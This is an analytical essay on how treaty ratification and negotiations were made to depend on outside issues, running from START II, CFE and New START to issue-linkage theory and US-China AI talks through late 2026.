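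Moscow stopped tying cuts in intermediate-range missiles to limits on missile defence, but it kept that condition for long-range weapons. The Harvard Crimson (1987) reported that after the Washington summit in December 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz said he saw no change in the Soviet position on this link. Reagan, however, said his understanding with Gorbachev had resolved the question. Shultz's reading proved more accurate, since it was not until September 1989 that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to conclude START I without an agreement on defences. Moscow kept a weaker form of the demand in its statement of June 1991, claiming a right to leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

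In less than five years, Moscow had turned a demand that blocked every nuclear agreement into an exit condition, which did not prevent any agreement. Gorbachev could make the first change with a single announcement because he had never put the demand into law. Putin could not do the same in 2000, because only the Russian parliament could change the condition for START II to enter into force.

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 over a Russian cruise missile that it said broke the range limit. Russia denied this and replied that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, but it had not left the treaty over the launchers.

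### The Adapted CFE Treaty and Russian troops abroad

In the next case, Western governments withheld ratification while Russia waited. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited how many tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and some of its former members were soon joining NATO, so limits on two blocs made little sense. On 19 November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the 30 parties signed an adapted treaty with separate limits for each country.

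At the same summit, Russia also agreed with Georgia to close two of its four military bases there by July 2001 and to negotiate over the other two. It also promised to remove its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001 and all its troops by the end of 2002. NATO governments then declared that they would ratify the adapted treaty only when Russia had kept these commitments. At first they also insisted that Russia bring its forces near Chechnya back within the treaty's limits, and by 2002 they accepted that it had.

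The demand was political, since the adapted treaty did not make the withdrawal of Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova a condition for entry into force. But all 30 signatories had to ratify the treaty, so the NATO governments' refusal had the same effect as such a condition. Russia argued that its promises on Georgia and Moldova were political and so had no legal connection to the treaty. NATO governments answered that Russia had made them as part of the same bargain. The parties had attached the promises to the Final Act they adopted with the treaty. The adapted treaty also strengthened the rule that foreign troops need the host country's consent, and neither Georgia nor Moldova consented to an indefinite stay.

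The pressure partly worked. Russia removed its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova on time and handed over one Georgian base, Vaziani, in 2001. In 2005 it agreed to leave the bases at Akhalkalaki and Batumi, and completed both withdrawals in 2007. Georgia was independently pressing for the same result, so the withdrawals there cannot be attributed only to the demand over ratification. At Gudauta, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia, Russia said it had closed the base but kept soldiers there. More than a thousand Russian troops also stayed in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, guarding about 20,000 tonnes of old ammunition. Removal of the ammunition stopped in 2004, after Moldova's president rejected a Russian plan to settle the conflict.

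Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia ratified the adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty. Ukraine's parliament approved it, but Ukraine never deposited its instrument of ratification. No NATO member ratified it, so it never entered into force. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 without having been parties to the original treaty, and they could join the adapted one only once it was in force. NATO governments were withholding ratification to press Russia to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova, but this also left three new members on Russia's border free of any treaty limits on their conventional forces. Russia increasingly resented this.

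Putin announced in April 2007 that Russia would stop carrying out the original treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December, a month after Russia had handed over Batumi. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. American diplomats then proposed "parallel actions", in which NATO countries would begin ratifying while Russia carried out its remaining commitments step by step. This might have settled who should move first, but Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008. Russia afterwards recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and stationed troops in both, which made the Georgian part of the demand practically impossible to meet. Russia left the CFE Treaty in November 2023, and NATO members suspended their participation the same day.

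This case closely resembles START II. In both, one side had ratified a revised agreement and the other had not, because of an outside issue on which the first side would not or could not give way. The older treaty also kept operating in both cases, which reduced the pressure to compromise.

But NATO governments could have dropped their demand at any time without anyone repealing a law. They kept it because they thought it wrong to accept foreign troops in a country that wanted them gone, and flexible wording would not have changed that. The case suggests that a political demand is easier to drop than one written into law only when the government making it comes to value the treaty more than the demand, as Gorbachev did in 1987.

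### New START: an exit condition Russia never used

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010 to replace the expired START I. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides again disagreed over missile defence. The preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and one article barred the parties from converting missile launchers into interceptor launchers, but the treaty set no limit on defences.

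When New START was signed, Russia issued a separate statement that the treaty could be viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in quality or quantity. Russia added that a build-up threatening its strategic forces would count among the extraordinary events that justified withdrawal. The United States replied that its defences were not directed at Russia and that it would go on improving them. The United States and the Soviet Union had a nearly identical exchange over START I in June 1991.

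Opponents of New START in the Senate feared that Russia's statement on missile defence would make presidents hesitate to build defences. Obama wrote to senators promising to complete the missile defences he had planned in Europe, and the resolution of ratification recorded that the Russian statement imposed no legal obligation on the United States. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Russia's ratification law listed American missile defence among the grounds for leaving the treaty, but did not make the exchange of ratification instruments conditional on any American action on missile defence. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, ten months after signature.

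The United States then did build up its missile defences, increasing its interceptors against long-range missiles from 30 to 44 and opening a site in Romania in 2016. Russia protested but stayed in New START, met its limits by the 2018 deadline and agreed in 2021 to extend it for five years. A likely reason is that the build-up remained small compared with Russia's forces. According to *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, current Russian and Chinese missiles could easily overwhelm 44 interceptors, and both governments worry more about what the United States may build in future.

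New START broke down over issues outside the treaty. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said the main reason was an American course "towards undermining Russia's security in all areas", according to Interfax. He saw no way to separate arms control from the two countries' poor relations.

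This was a much wider tie than the one Russia had announced in 2010, which concerned a build-up of missile defences. Analysts can at least count missile defences, but a complaint about hostility "in all areas" doesn't identify any particular action the other government could take to restore the treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control specialists, observes that keeping arms control separate from other disputes has become harder, and notes that the United States suspended its strategic dialogue with Russia in 2022.

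### After New START: the talks in late 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Liang's (2025) *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* reports that the offer would not hold if the United States took steps that upset the balance of deterrence, such as preparing to deploy missile interceptors in space. Putin was referring to Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's plan for a missile defence of the whole United States.

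Trump called the offer "a good idea" but never formally answered it. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on American and Russian strategic weapons. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). His condition concerned American warheads and launchers, not interceptors.

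The American government wants a broader treaty than New START. The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the government's senior arms control official, said its priorities were to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and to address the growth of China's arsenal. China refuses to join while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own. Russian specialists reply that if China joins, Britain and France should too.

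On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted. More encouragingly, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

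The next day, Ryabkov told reporters that the meeting might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, either between Russia and the United States or with China as well. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported his remarks in *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). In December, Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, confirmed in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations were under way in any format.

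Missile defence is very likely to return as a demand, though it is not currently a formal condition because there is no draft treaty for Russia to attach one to. In 2025 Ryabkov called Golden Dome "deeply destabilising", as Trevelyan reported in *'In ruins': Russia sees dim prospects for nuclear pact*, and Russia and China have jointly condemned the project. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, expects both countries to raise it in any negotiation, according to Averre's *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026).

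For now, though, Russian officials put more weight on the general relationship. In August 2026 Ryabkov tied resuming strategic talks to normal relations with the United States, the removal of basic security conflicts and attention to "all factors" affecting strategic stability. Missile defence is clearly one of those factors, but he did not name it in the remarks quoted in RIA Novosti's *Россия открыта для диалога по стратегической стабильности, заявил Рябков* (2026). In October he said he saw no preconditions in place for resuming the dialogue, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026).

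The United States and China have also tied arms control to other disputes. Trump has said that arms control talks with Russia might have to wait until the war in Ukraine ends. China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a first meeting in November 2023 because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. A successor to New START therefore faces political demands from all three governments before anyone has drafted a text. Several of these demands concern conflicts much harder to settle than the rules for interceptor tests that Russia wanted approved in 2000.

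### The 1991 pledges: reciprocity without ratification

Russia's observance of the old limits now rests only on a declaration. Washington and Moscow have relied on declarations before, with better results. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land-based missiles, take all tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and end the round-the-clock alert of its bombers. He asked Gorbachev to respond in kind but did not wait for Soviet agreement. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

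The pledges needed no ratification, so neither legislature could attach conditions to them. Both countries acted quickly, withdrawing weapons before START II was signed. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical weapons that the Soviet army had kept in other republics, and in July Bush announced that the United States had completed its own withdrawals from ships and from land bases abroad.

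In the same speech, Bush also asked Moscow to permit limited defences against small missile attacks and proposed a ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which later became the central provision of START II. Gorbachev agreed to discuss defences. Neither leader made the withdrawal of tactical weapons conditional on an agreement about missile defence, so the withdrawals could proceed without one.

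Gorbachev did make one proposal conditional on a matching American step, suggesting that both countries move the nuclear bombs of their front-line aircraft into central storage. The United States wanted to keep its bombs in Europe and did not accept.

The other pledges owed much of their success to circumstances. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments wanted thousands of small, easily moved weapons under secure control, whatever the other did. The American military had also lost interest in nuclear artillery after the Warsaw Pact collapsed. The pledges show that governments can act fast when they already want to, but are weak evidence that a government would accept a burdensome limit on the same terms.

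The informality of the 1991 pledges also had drawbacks. The two countries never agreed on inspections or exchanged detailed figures, and American officials later accused Russia of not finishing the cuts to its ground forces' weapons. No treaty has ever limited the number of tactical warheads. When DiNanno complained in February 2026 of an "intolerable disadvantage", he meant Russia's lead in these weapons, which the pledges were meant to reduce.

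### The cases compared

| Agreement | Outside issue | Form of the tie | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| START II | American approval of the 1997 missile defence texts | Entry condition in Russian law | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty | Limits on SDI | Soviet political demand before signature | Moscow dropped the demand in February 1987; in force from June 1988 to August 2019 |
| Adapted CFE Treaty | Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova | Political demand by NATO governments, with the effect of an entry condition | Never entered into force; Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left in 2023 |
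| New START | Growth of American missile defences | Exit condition declared by Russia | In force from 2011 to 2026; Russia never used the condition but suspended the treaty in 2023 over Ukraine |
| 1991 pledges | None for most steps | Each side expected the other to respond | Largely carried out, without verification |
| Successor to New START | Relations with Russia, the war in Ukraine, probably missile defence | Political demands | No negotiations as of December 2026 |

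Part of the pattern in the table is true by definition, since only an entry condition can keep a treaty from entering into force. It is more informative that exit conditions did little harm once treaties were in force. Russia stayed in both START I and New START, even though the event named in its exit condition happened in full for START I and in part for New START.

The type of condition attached to a treaty may partly reflect how much legislators and governments dislike the treaty. They have more reason to block a treaty they dislike than one they value, and the Duma disliked START II far more than the Russian parliament disliked New START. A treaty with a condition on its entry into force might therefore have a poor chance of taking effect even without that condition.

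The cases also cannot establish how often such ties make treaties fail. They are well known, and were chosen because the tie was visible and the outcome mattered. They leave out agreements that governments never attempted because of a tie, and successes in which one side met a condition and historians wrote little about it. The cases are not independent either, since Moscow and Washington appear in every row and missile defence in most of them.

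Even without these problems, there are too few cases to estimate a failure rate. If START I is included, governments or parliaments withheld ratification of three of these treaties over an outside issue, and two of the three never entered into force. Even if these three were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. A reliable estimate would require much larger samples, like those used in statistical studies of issue linkage.

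## What research on issue linkage predicts

Much of the early research on issue linkage argued in its favour. Economists and political scientists were looking for ways to help governments reach more agreements, and combining issues seemed to be one. Later researchers found that linking issues can also make agreements harder to reach or keep.

### Trading one issue for another

The case for linkage starts from ordinary trade. Two countries may each gain from one agreement and lose from another. If neither can compensate the other with money, the loser on each issue refuses and they agree on nothing. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that such countries can both gain by settling the two issues together. A hypothetical example shows how:

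| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Country B | −2 | +5 | +3 |

Country B would reject an agreement on issue 1 alone, and country A would reject one on issue 2 alone, but each country gains 3 from accepting both.

Tollison and Willett thought that most of the well-known linkage proposals of the 1970s came from governments trying to turn bargaining power or a veto in one area into concessions in another. The Duma used START II this way against NATO enlargement in 1996, when deputies offered the United States nothing new and only withheld something it wanted. The 1997 New York agreements were closer to a trade because each side gained something it wanted.

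Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can also destroy a deal. Suppose country B now demands action on a third issue, which would leave A worse off by 4 and B better off by only 1. Country A would lose 1 overall and refuse, so B would miss out on the 3 it could have had. Dropping the third issue would make the deal possible again. Sebenius warned that unforeseen connections between issues and the burden of negotiating over them can make such calculations wrong.

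Linkage can also change which countries take part. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, studied issues on which countries are tempted to leave the effort to others, such as cutting emissions. Linking an agreement on such an issue to a second agreement may bring more countries into the first but leave fewer in the second.

These models usually treat each country as a single decision-maker that knows what a deal is worth to it. That assumption fits START II badly. Clinton's government had signed the 1997 texts, but many of the senators whose votes he needed found them unacceptable.

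### Negotiators and ratifiers

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each must also win approval at home. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval there, and two governments can conclude a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Legislators cannot change the text alone, so an amendment amounts to a rejection unless the other country accepts it. By that standard, the Duma's vote of April 2000 was closer to a counter-offer than to an acceptance.

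Linkage can enlarge a win-set. Putnam's opening example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. Each policy already had supporters at home, but they were too weak to win without an international bargain. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested a similar idea on American farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union, and found that more linkage went with more liberalisation. The test was indirect because Davis inferred linkage from the institutions in which the talks took place rather than from individual offers.

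A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can tell the other side that parliament will reject anything less. Article 9 of the Russian ratification law gave Putin this argument. But the argument works only if the other government can deliver what the negotiator asks for, and Clinton could not do so without the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The Duma had therefore committed Putin to a demand that lay outside the American win-set.

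Disputes at one level can also spread to the other. *Linkage Politics*, which combines Putnam's idea with a model of repeated cooperation, shows that a broken domestic bargain can end cooperation between countries, and vice versa. This link can also strengthen cooperation at both levels, because anyone who breaks one bargain risks losing the other. A mild case of a dispute spreading occurred in 1995, when a domestic quarrel over the State Department's agencies delayed START II until it was settled.

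### Evidence from alliance negotiations

Studying only signed treaties cannot show whether linkage helped states reach agreement, because it leaves out the negotiations that failed. For *Does Issue Linkage Work*, Poast (2012) searched diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form military alliances and combined them with a database of alliances that formed. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state. Of these, 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not.

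Poast counted an offer of trade cooperation as linkage, since states normally negotiate trade and alliances separately. He compared alliance negotiations that included such an offer with similar ones that did not, controlling for factors such as the size of the armed forces and the number of states involved. From 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, a result also reported in his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. Historians may have left some trade offers out of their accounts of failed talks, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for this, Poast put the effect at no more than 23 points.

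Both estimates rest on very few cases. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer, and another eight included an offer of aid. This rarity suggests that linkage has drawbacks that the simple theory omits, such as domestic opposition to the added terms.

The same method gave the opposite result for 1815 to 1859, when trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though the sample was even smaller. Poast's explanation is that European governments did not yet value free trade, so offering it gained little. Some of these offers also resembled demands. In 1816, Britain would help Spain suppress rebellions in its colonies only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused. If Poast's explanation is right, linkage helps mainly when it gives the other side something it wants.

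Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility*, examined whether linkage also makes states keep their promises. He studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and face a high risk of invasion, because their allies have strong reasons to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the alliance terms for advantage less often. However, governments may add trade provisions mainly to alliances they already intend to honour, and the comparison cannot fully exclude this.

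Poast's later book instead emphasizes whether the parties agree on whom they would fight and how. Alliance talks tend to succeed when they agree, and to fail when they disagree and have attractive alternatives, according to a roundtable on the book at ISSF, a forum for security studies. A trade offer may still help close a deal between governments with compatible aims, but it probably cannot make up for incompatible ones.

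Poast's results are also weak evidence about entry conditions like Russia's. He studied inducements that one side offered during negotiations, whereas the Duma added a requirement after negotiations had ended. *Levels of Linkage*, a study of how states reach consensus, distinguishes trades within one agreement from trades across several. Legislators can settle both halves of a trade with a single vote if one treaty contains them, but when the halves are in separate texts, as with START II and the 1997 agreements, legislators can approve one and not the other.

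### How a link can save a weak agreement or break a sound one

No outside authority enforces most agreements between sovereign states, so each party cooperates only while it gains more from cooperating than from cheating. Suppose a party that cheats makes a one-off gain but loses the benefits of cooperation in every later period, and that it values each period at 60% of the one before. The lost benefits are then worth 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 and so on, or 1.5 times the benefits of a single period. The agreement holds if this exceeds the gain from cheating.

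| | Gain from cheating | Value per period | 1.5 × value | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A alone | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Issue B alone | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| A and B linked | 5.5 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| B alone, after its value falls to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A and B linked, after B's value falls to 1 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 | No |

When the issues are linked, cheating on either one ends cooperation on both, so a party that cheats will cheat on both at once and gain 5.5. The link works at first because issue B has 2 to spare and issue A is short by only 1.5. When B's value falls to 1, B has only 0.5 to spare, which is too little to cover A's shortfall. Cooperation then ends on both issues, although B would have survived alone. With these figures, the linked agreement fails once B's value drops below about 1.67, whereas B alone would hold until about 0.67.

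Patience matters in the same way. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) showed in *Multigame contact and cooperation* that linkage helps only when the parties are moderately patient. With the table's original figures, both agreements hold without a link if the parties value the next period at least about 69% as much as the present one. Between 58% and 69%, both hold only if they are linked. Between 33% and 58%, B can hold only if the agreements are not linked.

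The remedy is to untie the issues once the link stops helping, as Gorbachev did with intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

In the example, the link only moves B's surplus to A and creates no new reason to cooperate. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* calls this reallocating "slack enforcement power". It finds that linkage makes cooperation harder when the issues are complements, meaning that progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable. Losing one agreement then makes the other less valuable, so losing both hurts less than the two separate losses added together, and the threat of losing both is weaker. Limits on warheads and limits on missile defence were probably complements for Russia, since deep cuts are safer when the other side's defences are small. Theorists have not settled whether linkage generally makes cooperation harder in such cases.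 Limao modelled tariffs and environmental taxes and found that linkage can increase cooperation on both when the two policies reinforce each other.

### Linked games in the laboratory

Montez and colleagues also tested the theory on 436 students in Lausanne. Each student played two repeated games at the same time, either with one partner or with a different partner in each. Mutual cooperation earned a player 135 points per round in either game. Betraying a cooperative partner earned 216 points in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one, so cooperation was harder to sustain in the hard game.

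The theory predicted that having a single partner would make cooperation possible in the hard game when each further round had a 50% chance of taking place. In the experiment, cooperation in that game did not increase, and overall cooperation was about the same with one partner as with two. But students did link the games. When they had been cooperating in both and were betrayed in one, they stopped cooperating in both 25% of the time with a single partner, compared with 15% with two. They also forgave the betrayal completely more often with a single partner, 30% of the time compared with 17%.

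The two responses roughly cancelled out in the averages. In the published version, *Multigame Contact*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024) reported that playing both games with a single partner made mutual cooperation in both more likely, but also mutual defection in both. Their next experiment, in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games* (2025), was less favourable to linkage. It replaced one of the games with one in which players mainly needed to coordinate. Having a single partner could then reduce both cooperation and coordination, and it lowered earnings. Many players punished a betrayal only in the game where it happened, so the threat of wider punishment did not deter enough betrayals. When players did punish across games, they damaged cooperation that had been working.

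Students playing for about 30 Swiss francs are a poor substitute for governments, which can explain their threats and negotiate for years. Still, the experiments suggest a weakness in the theory, which assumes that each party knows how the other will respond to a breach. Russia never carried out most of its threats over the ABM Treaty, which left similar doubt about how it would respond.

### When the value of an agreement is uncertain

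Governments often sign agreements without knowing how valuable they will be later. *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2023) compares linked agreements with separate ones ("ringfencing") when either country may leave after a bad result. A country with two separate agreements can leave only the one that turned out badly. If the agreements are linked, it must keep both or leave both, so a good result on one issue may persuade it to accept a bad result on the other. This protects its partner, but the country sometimes has to bear a loss it could otherwise have escaped.

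Suppose each agreement has an 80% chance of turning out well for each country, independently of everything else. A good result is worth 10 to a country, but if either country leaves an agreement, both get nothing from it. Both countries then stay in a given agreement 64% of the time, so each agreement is worth 6.4 to each country on average, and two separate agreements are worth 12.8.

If a bad result is worth −4, the linked agreement is worth more than the separate ones. A country gets two good results 64% of the time, worth 20, and one of each 32% of the time, worth 6, which averages 14.72. Multiplying that by the 96% chance that its partner stays gives about 14.1. If a bad result is worth −9, the linked agreement is worth about 12.6, slightly less than the separate ones, even though each issue is still worth having on average.

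The draft version, *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (2019), finds that when every result within a fixed range is equally likely, separate agreements do better than linked ones once the worst possible loss exceeds about twice the average benefit. Linkage works best when the two issues have similar chances of turning out well, and combining a promising issue with a doubtful one is usually a mistake.

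These results assume that luck on one issue is unrelated to luck on the other. But a war or a change of government can damage several agreements at once. *Take one or more at a time* (Stähler and Vaaßen, 2025) found that such common shocks favour separate agreements. A good result on one issue can make up for a bad one on the other only if the two do not usually go wrong together.

### Several entry conditions at once

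An entry condition is stricter than the links in these models, because meeting one condition cannot make up for missing another. If a treaty has three independent conditions, each 80% likely to be met, the chance of meeting all three is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| Number of conditions | Each 80% likely | Each 90% likely | Each 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
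| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |

Conditions on one treaty are rarely independent. For example, the same senators would have decided on all five texts in Article 9. Three conditions that are each 80% likely have an 80% chance of all being met if they always succeed or fail together, but only a 40% chance if no two ever fail together. The second case could occur if a president has enough support in the legislature to win most of the votes but not all.

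Conditions that depend on the general relationship between two countries tend to fail together. Suppose relations are good 80% of the time and bad the other 20%, and each condition has a 95% chance of being met when relations are good and a 20% chance when they are bad. Each condition is still 80% likely overall, and the chance of meeting all three rises to about 69%, but that chance is below 1% when relations are bad.

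How closely the conditions are connected also affects how much a government gains by dropping one. With three independent conditions, dropping one raises the chance of success from 51% to 64%. When the conditions all depend on the general relationship between the countries, dropping one raises the chance only from 69% to 73%, because whatever blocks one will usually block the others. Much the same senators opposed each of the missile defence texts in Article 9, so removing any one of them would have done little to improve START II's chances.

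## 2024–2026: AI agreements and the issues tied to them

American and Chinese officials have held talks about AI, agreed on a channel for incidents, and declared that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps is a ratified treaty, and none limits what AI companies may build, though researchers have proposed treaties that would. No AI agreement between the two countries has come before either legislature, so neither could have attached a condition like Article 9 of Russia's START II law. The nearest equivalent is a sentence in a technology agreement the United States and Britain signed in September 2025.

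Governments can also tie AI to other subjects through political demands alone. But leaders often discuss many subjects at one meeting, so a shared agenda is weak evidence that a government made one subject depend on another. Trump and Xi, for example, met in May, September and November 2026 and covered trade, Iran and AI, among many other subjects.

### From the first talks to the decision of May 2026

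The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American controls on exports of AI chips, but did not make the issue a condition for continuing the talks.

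The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, with support from technical agencies. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks. If so, China had more reason than the United States to let the talks depend on the state of the relationship.

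In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi reached a more specific understanding. The White House announced that both sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no legal force, but it was the first time the two leaders had formally agreed that AI should not make these decisions on its own.

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in a broader dialogue on AI safety, and the US and Chinese governments argued mostly about chips and computing power. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced that they had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments.

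Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

### The terms published in August

On 30 August, less than a month before Xi was due in Washington, a Chinese social media account called Yuyuantantian published terms for the talks. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and officials often use it to signal their thinking, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. The post said that before any "substantive" discussion, the United States must prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also accused the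 American AI company Anthropic, which had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services, of bad behaviour.

A further demand was that all parties jointly draw the line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition". The United States justifies its chip controls on security grounds, so accepting a joint definition would give China a say in which of those controls count as security measures.

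China did not treat the terms as a condition for entering the talks, although they read like one. Its officials discussed AI with the Americans about three weeks later, and nothing suggests that the United States had met the terms by then. In May Bessent had described American companies' safety cooperation with the government as entirely voluntary. Either Beijing dropped the demand or it did not count the September talks as "substantive". Beijing could easily do either because the terms came from a media account and the Chinese government had never formally adopted them.

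### The September dialogue and incident channel

The September discussion took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States just before Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the 2024 talks separately from trade.

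Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments said they had established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text used "AI".

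The channel is the most concrete result so far, but neither government has explained much about how it will work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. The leaders also did not agree to slow AI development. According to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), both had rejected recent calls to do so from inside the American technology industry.

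Neither published statement on the dialogue makes it conditional on trade or anything else. But officials had just discussed AI within the trade consultations, and Bessent, who handles much of the trade relationship, also worked on the incident channel. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could lose the people and meetings it has relied on. On 28 September Guo called the dialogue "integral to the vision of a constructive China-U.S. relationship", as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That phrase would make it easy for China to stop talking if it decided that the relationship was no longer constructive, though Guo made no threat to do so.

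### What happened in November

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. No report of a separate session or its results seems to have appeared by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the American side made two claims about their conversation.

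Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI.

Bessent made the other claim on CNBC the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which is a much smaller category. Without a joint text, nobody outside the meeting can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he understood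 the exchange as an agreement.

Bessent added that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. That is plausible for a statement that requires neither military to give up much at present, but it gives little indication of whether a more demanding commitment would survive a dispute over chips.

### What the two governments negotiated alongside AI

| Issue | Position after the Shenzhen summit | Connection with the AI talks |
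|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Due to expire on 10 January 2027 | Officials discussed AI within the trade consultations in September |
| Tariff cuts | Proposed for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but not final | Same summits |
| Rare earths | Supply still in dispute | Same summits |
| Chip exports | The United States tightened its controls on 16 November | China objected to the controls at the 2024 AI talks |
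| Taiwan | Unresolved | None stated; China stopped nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan in 2024 |

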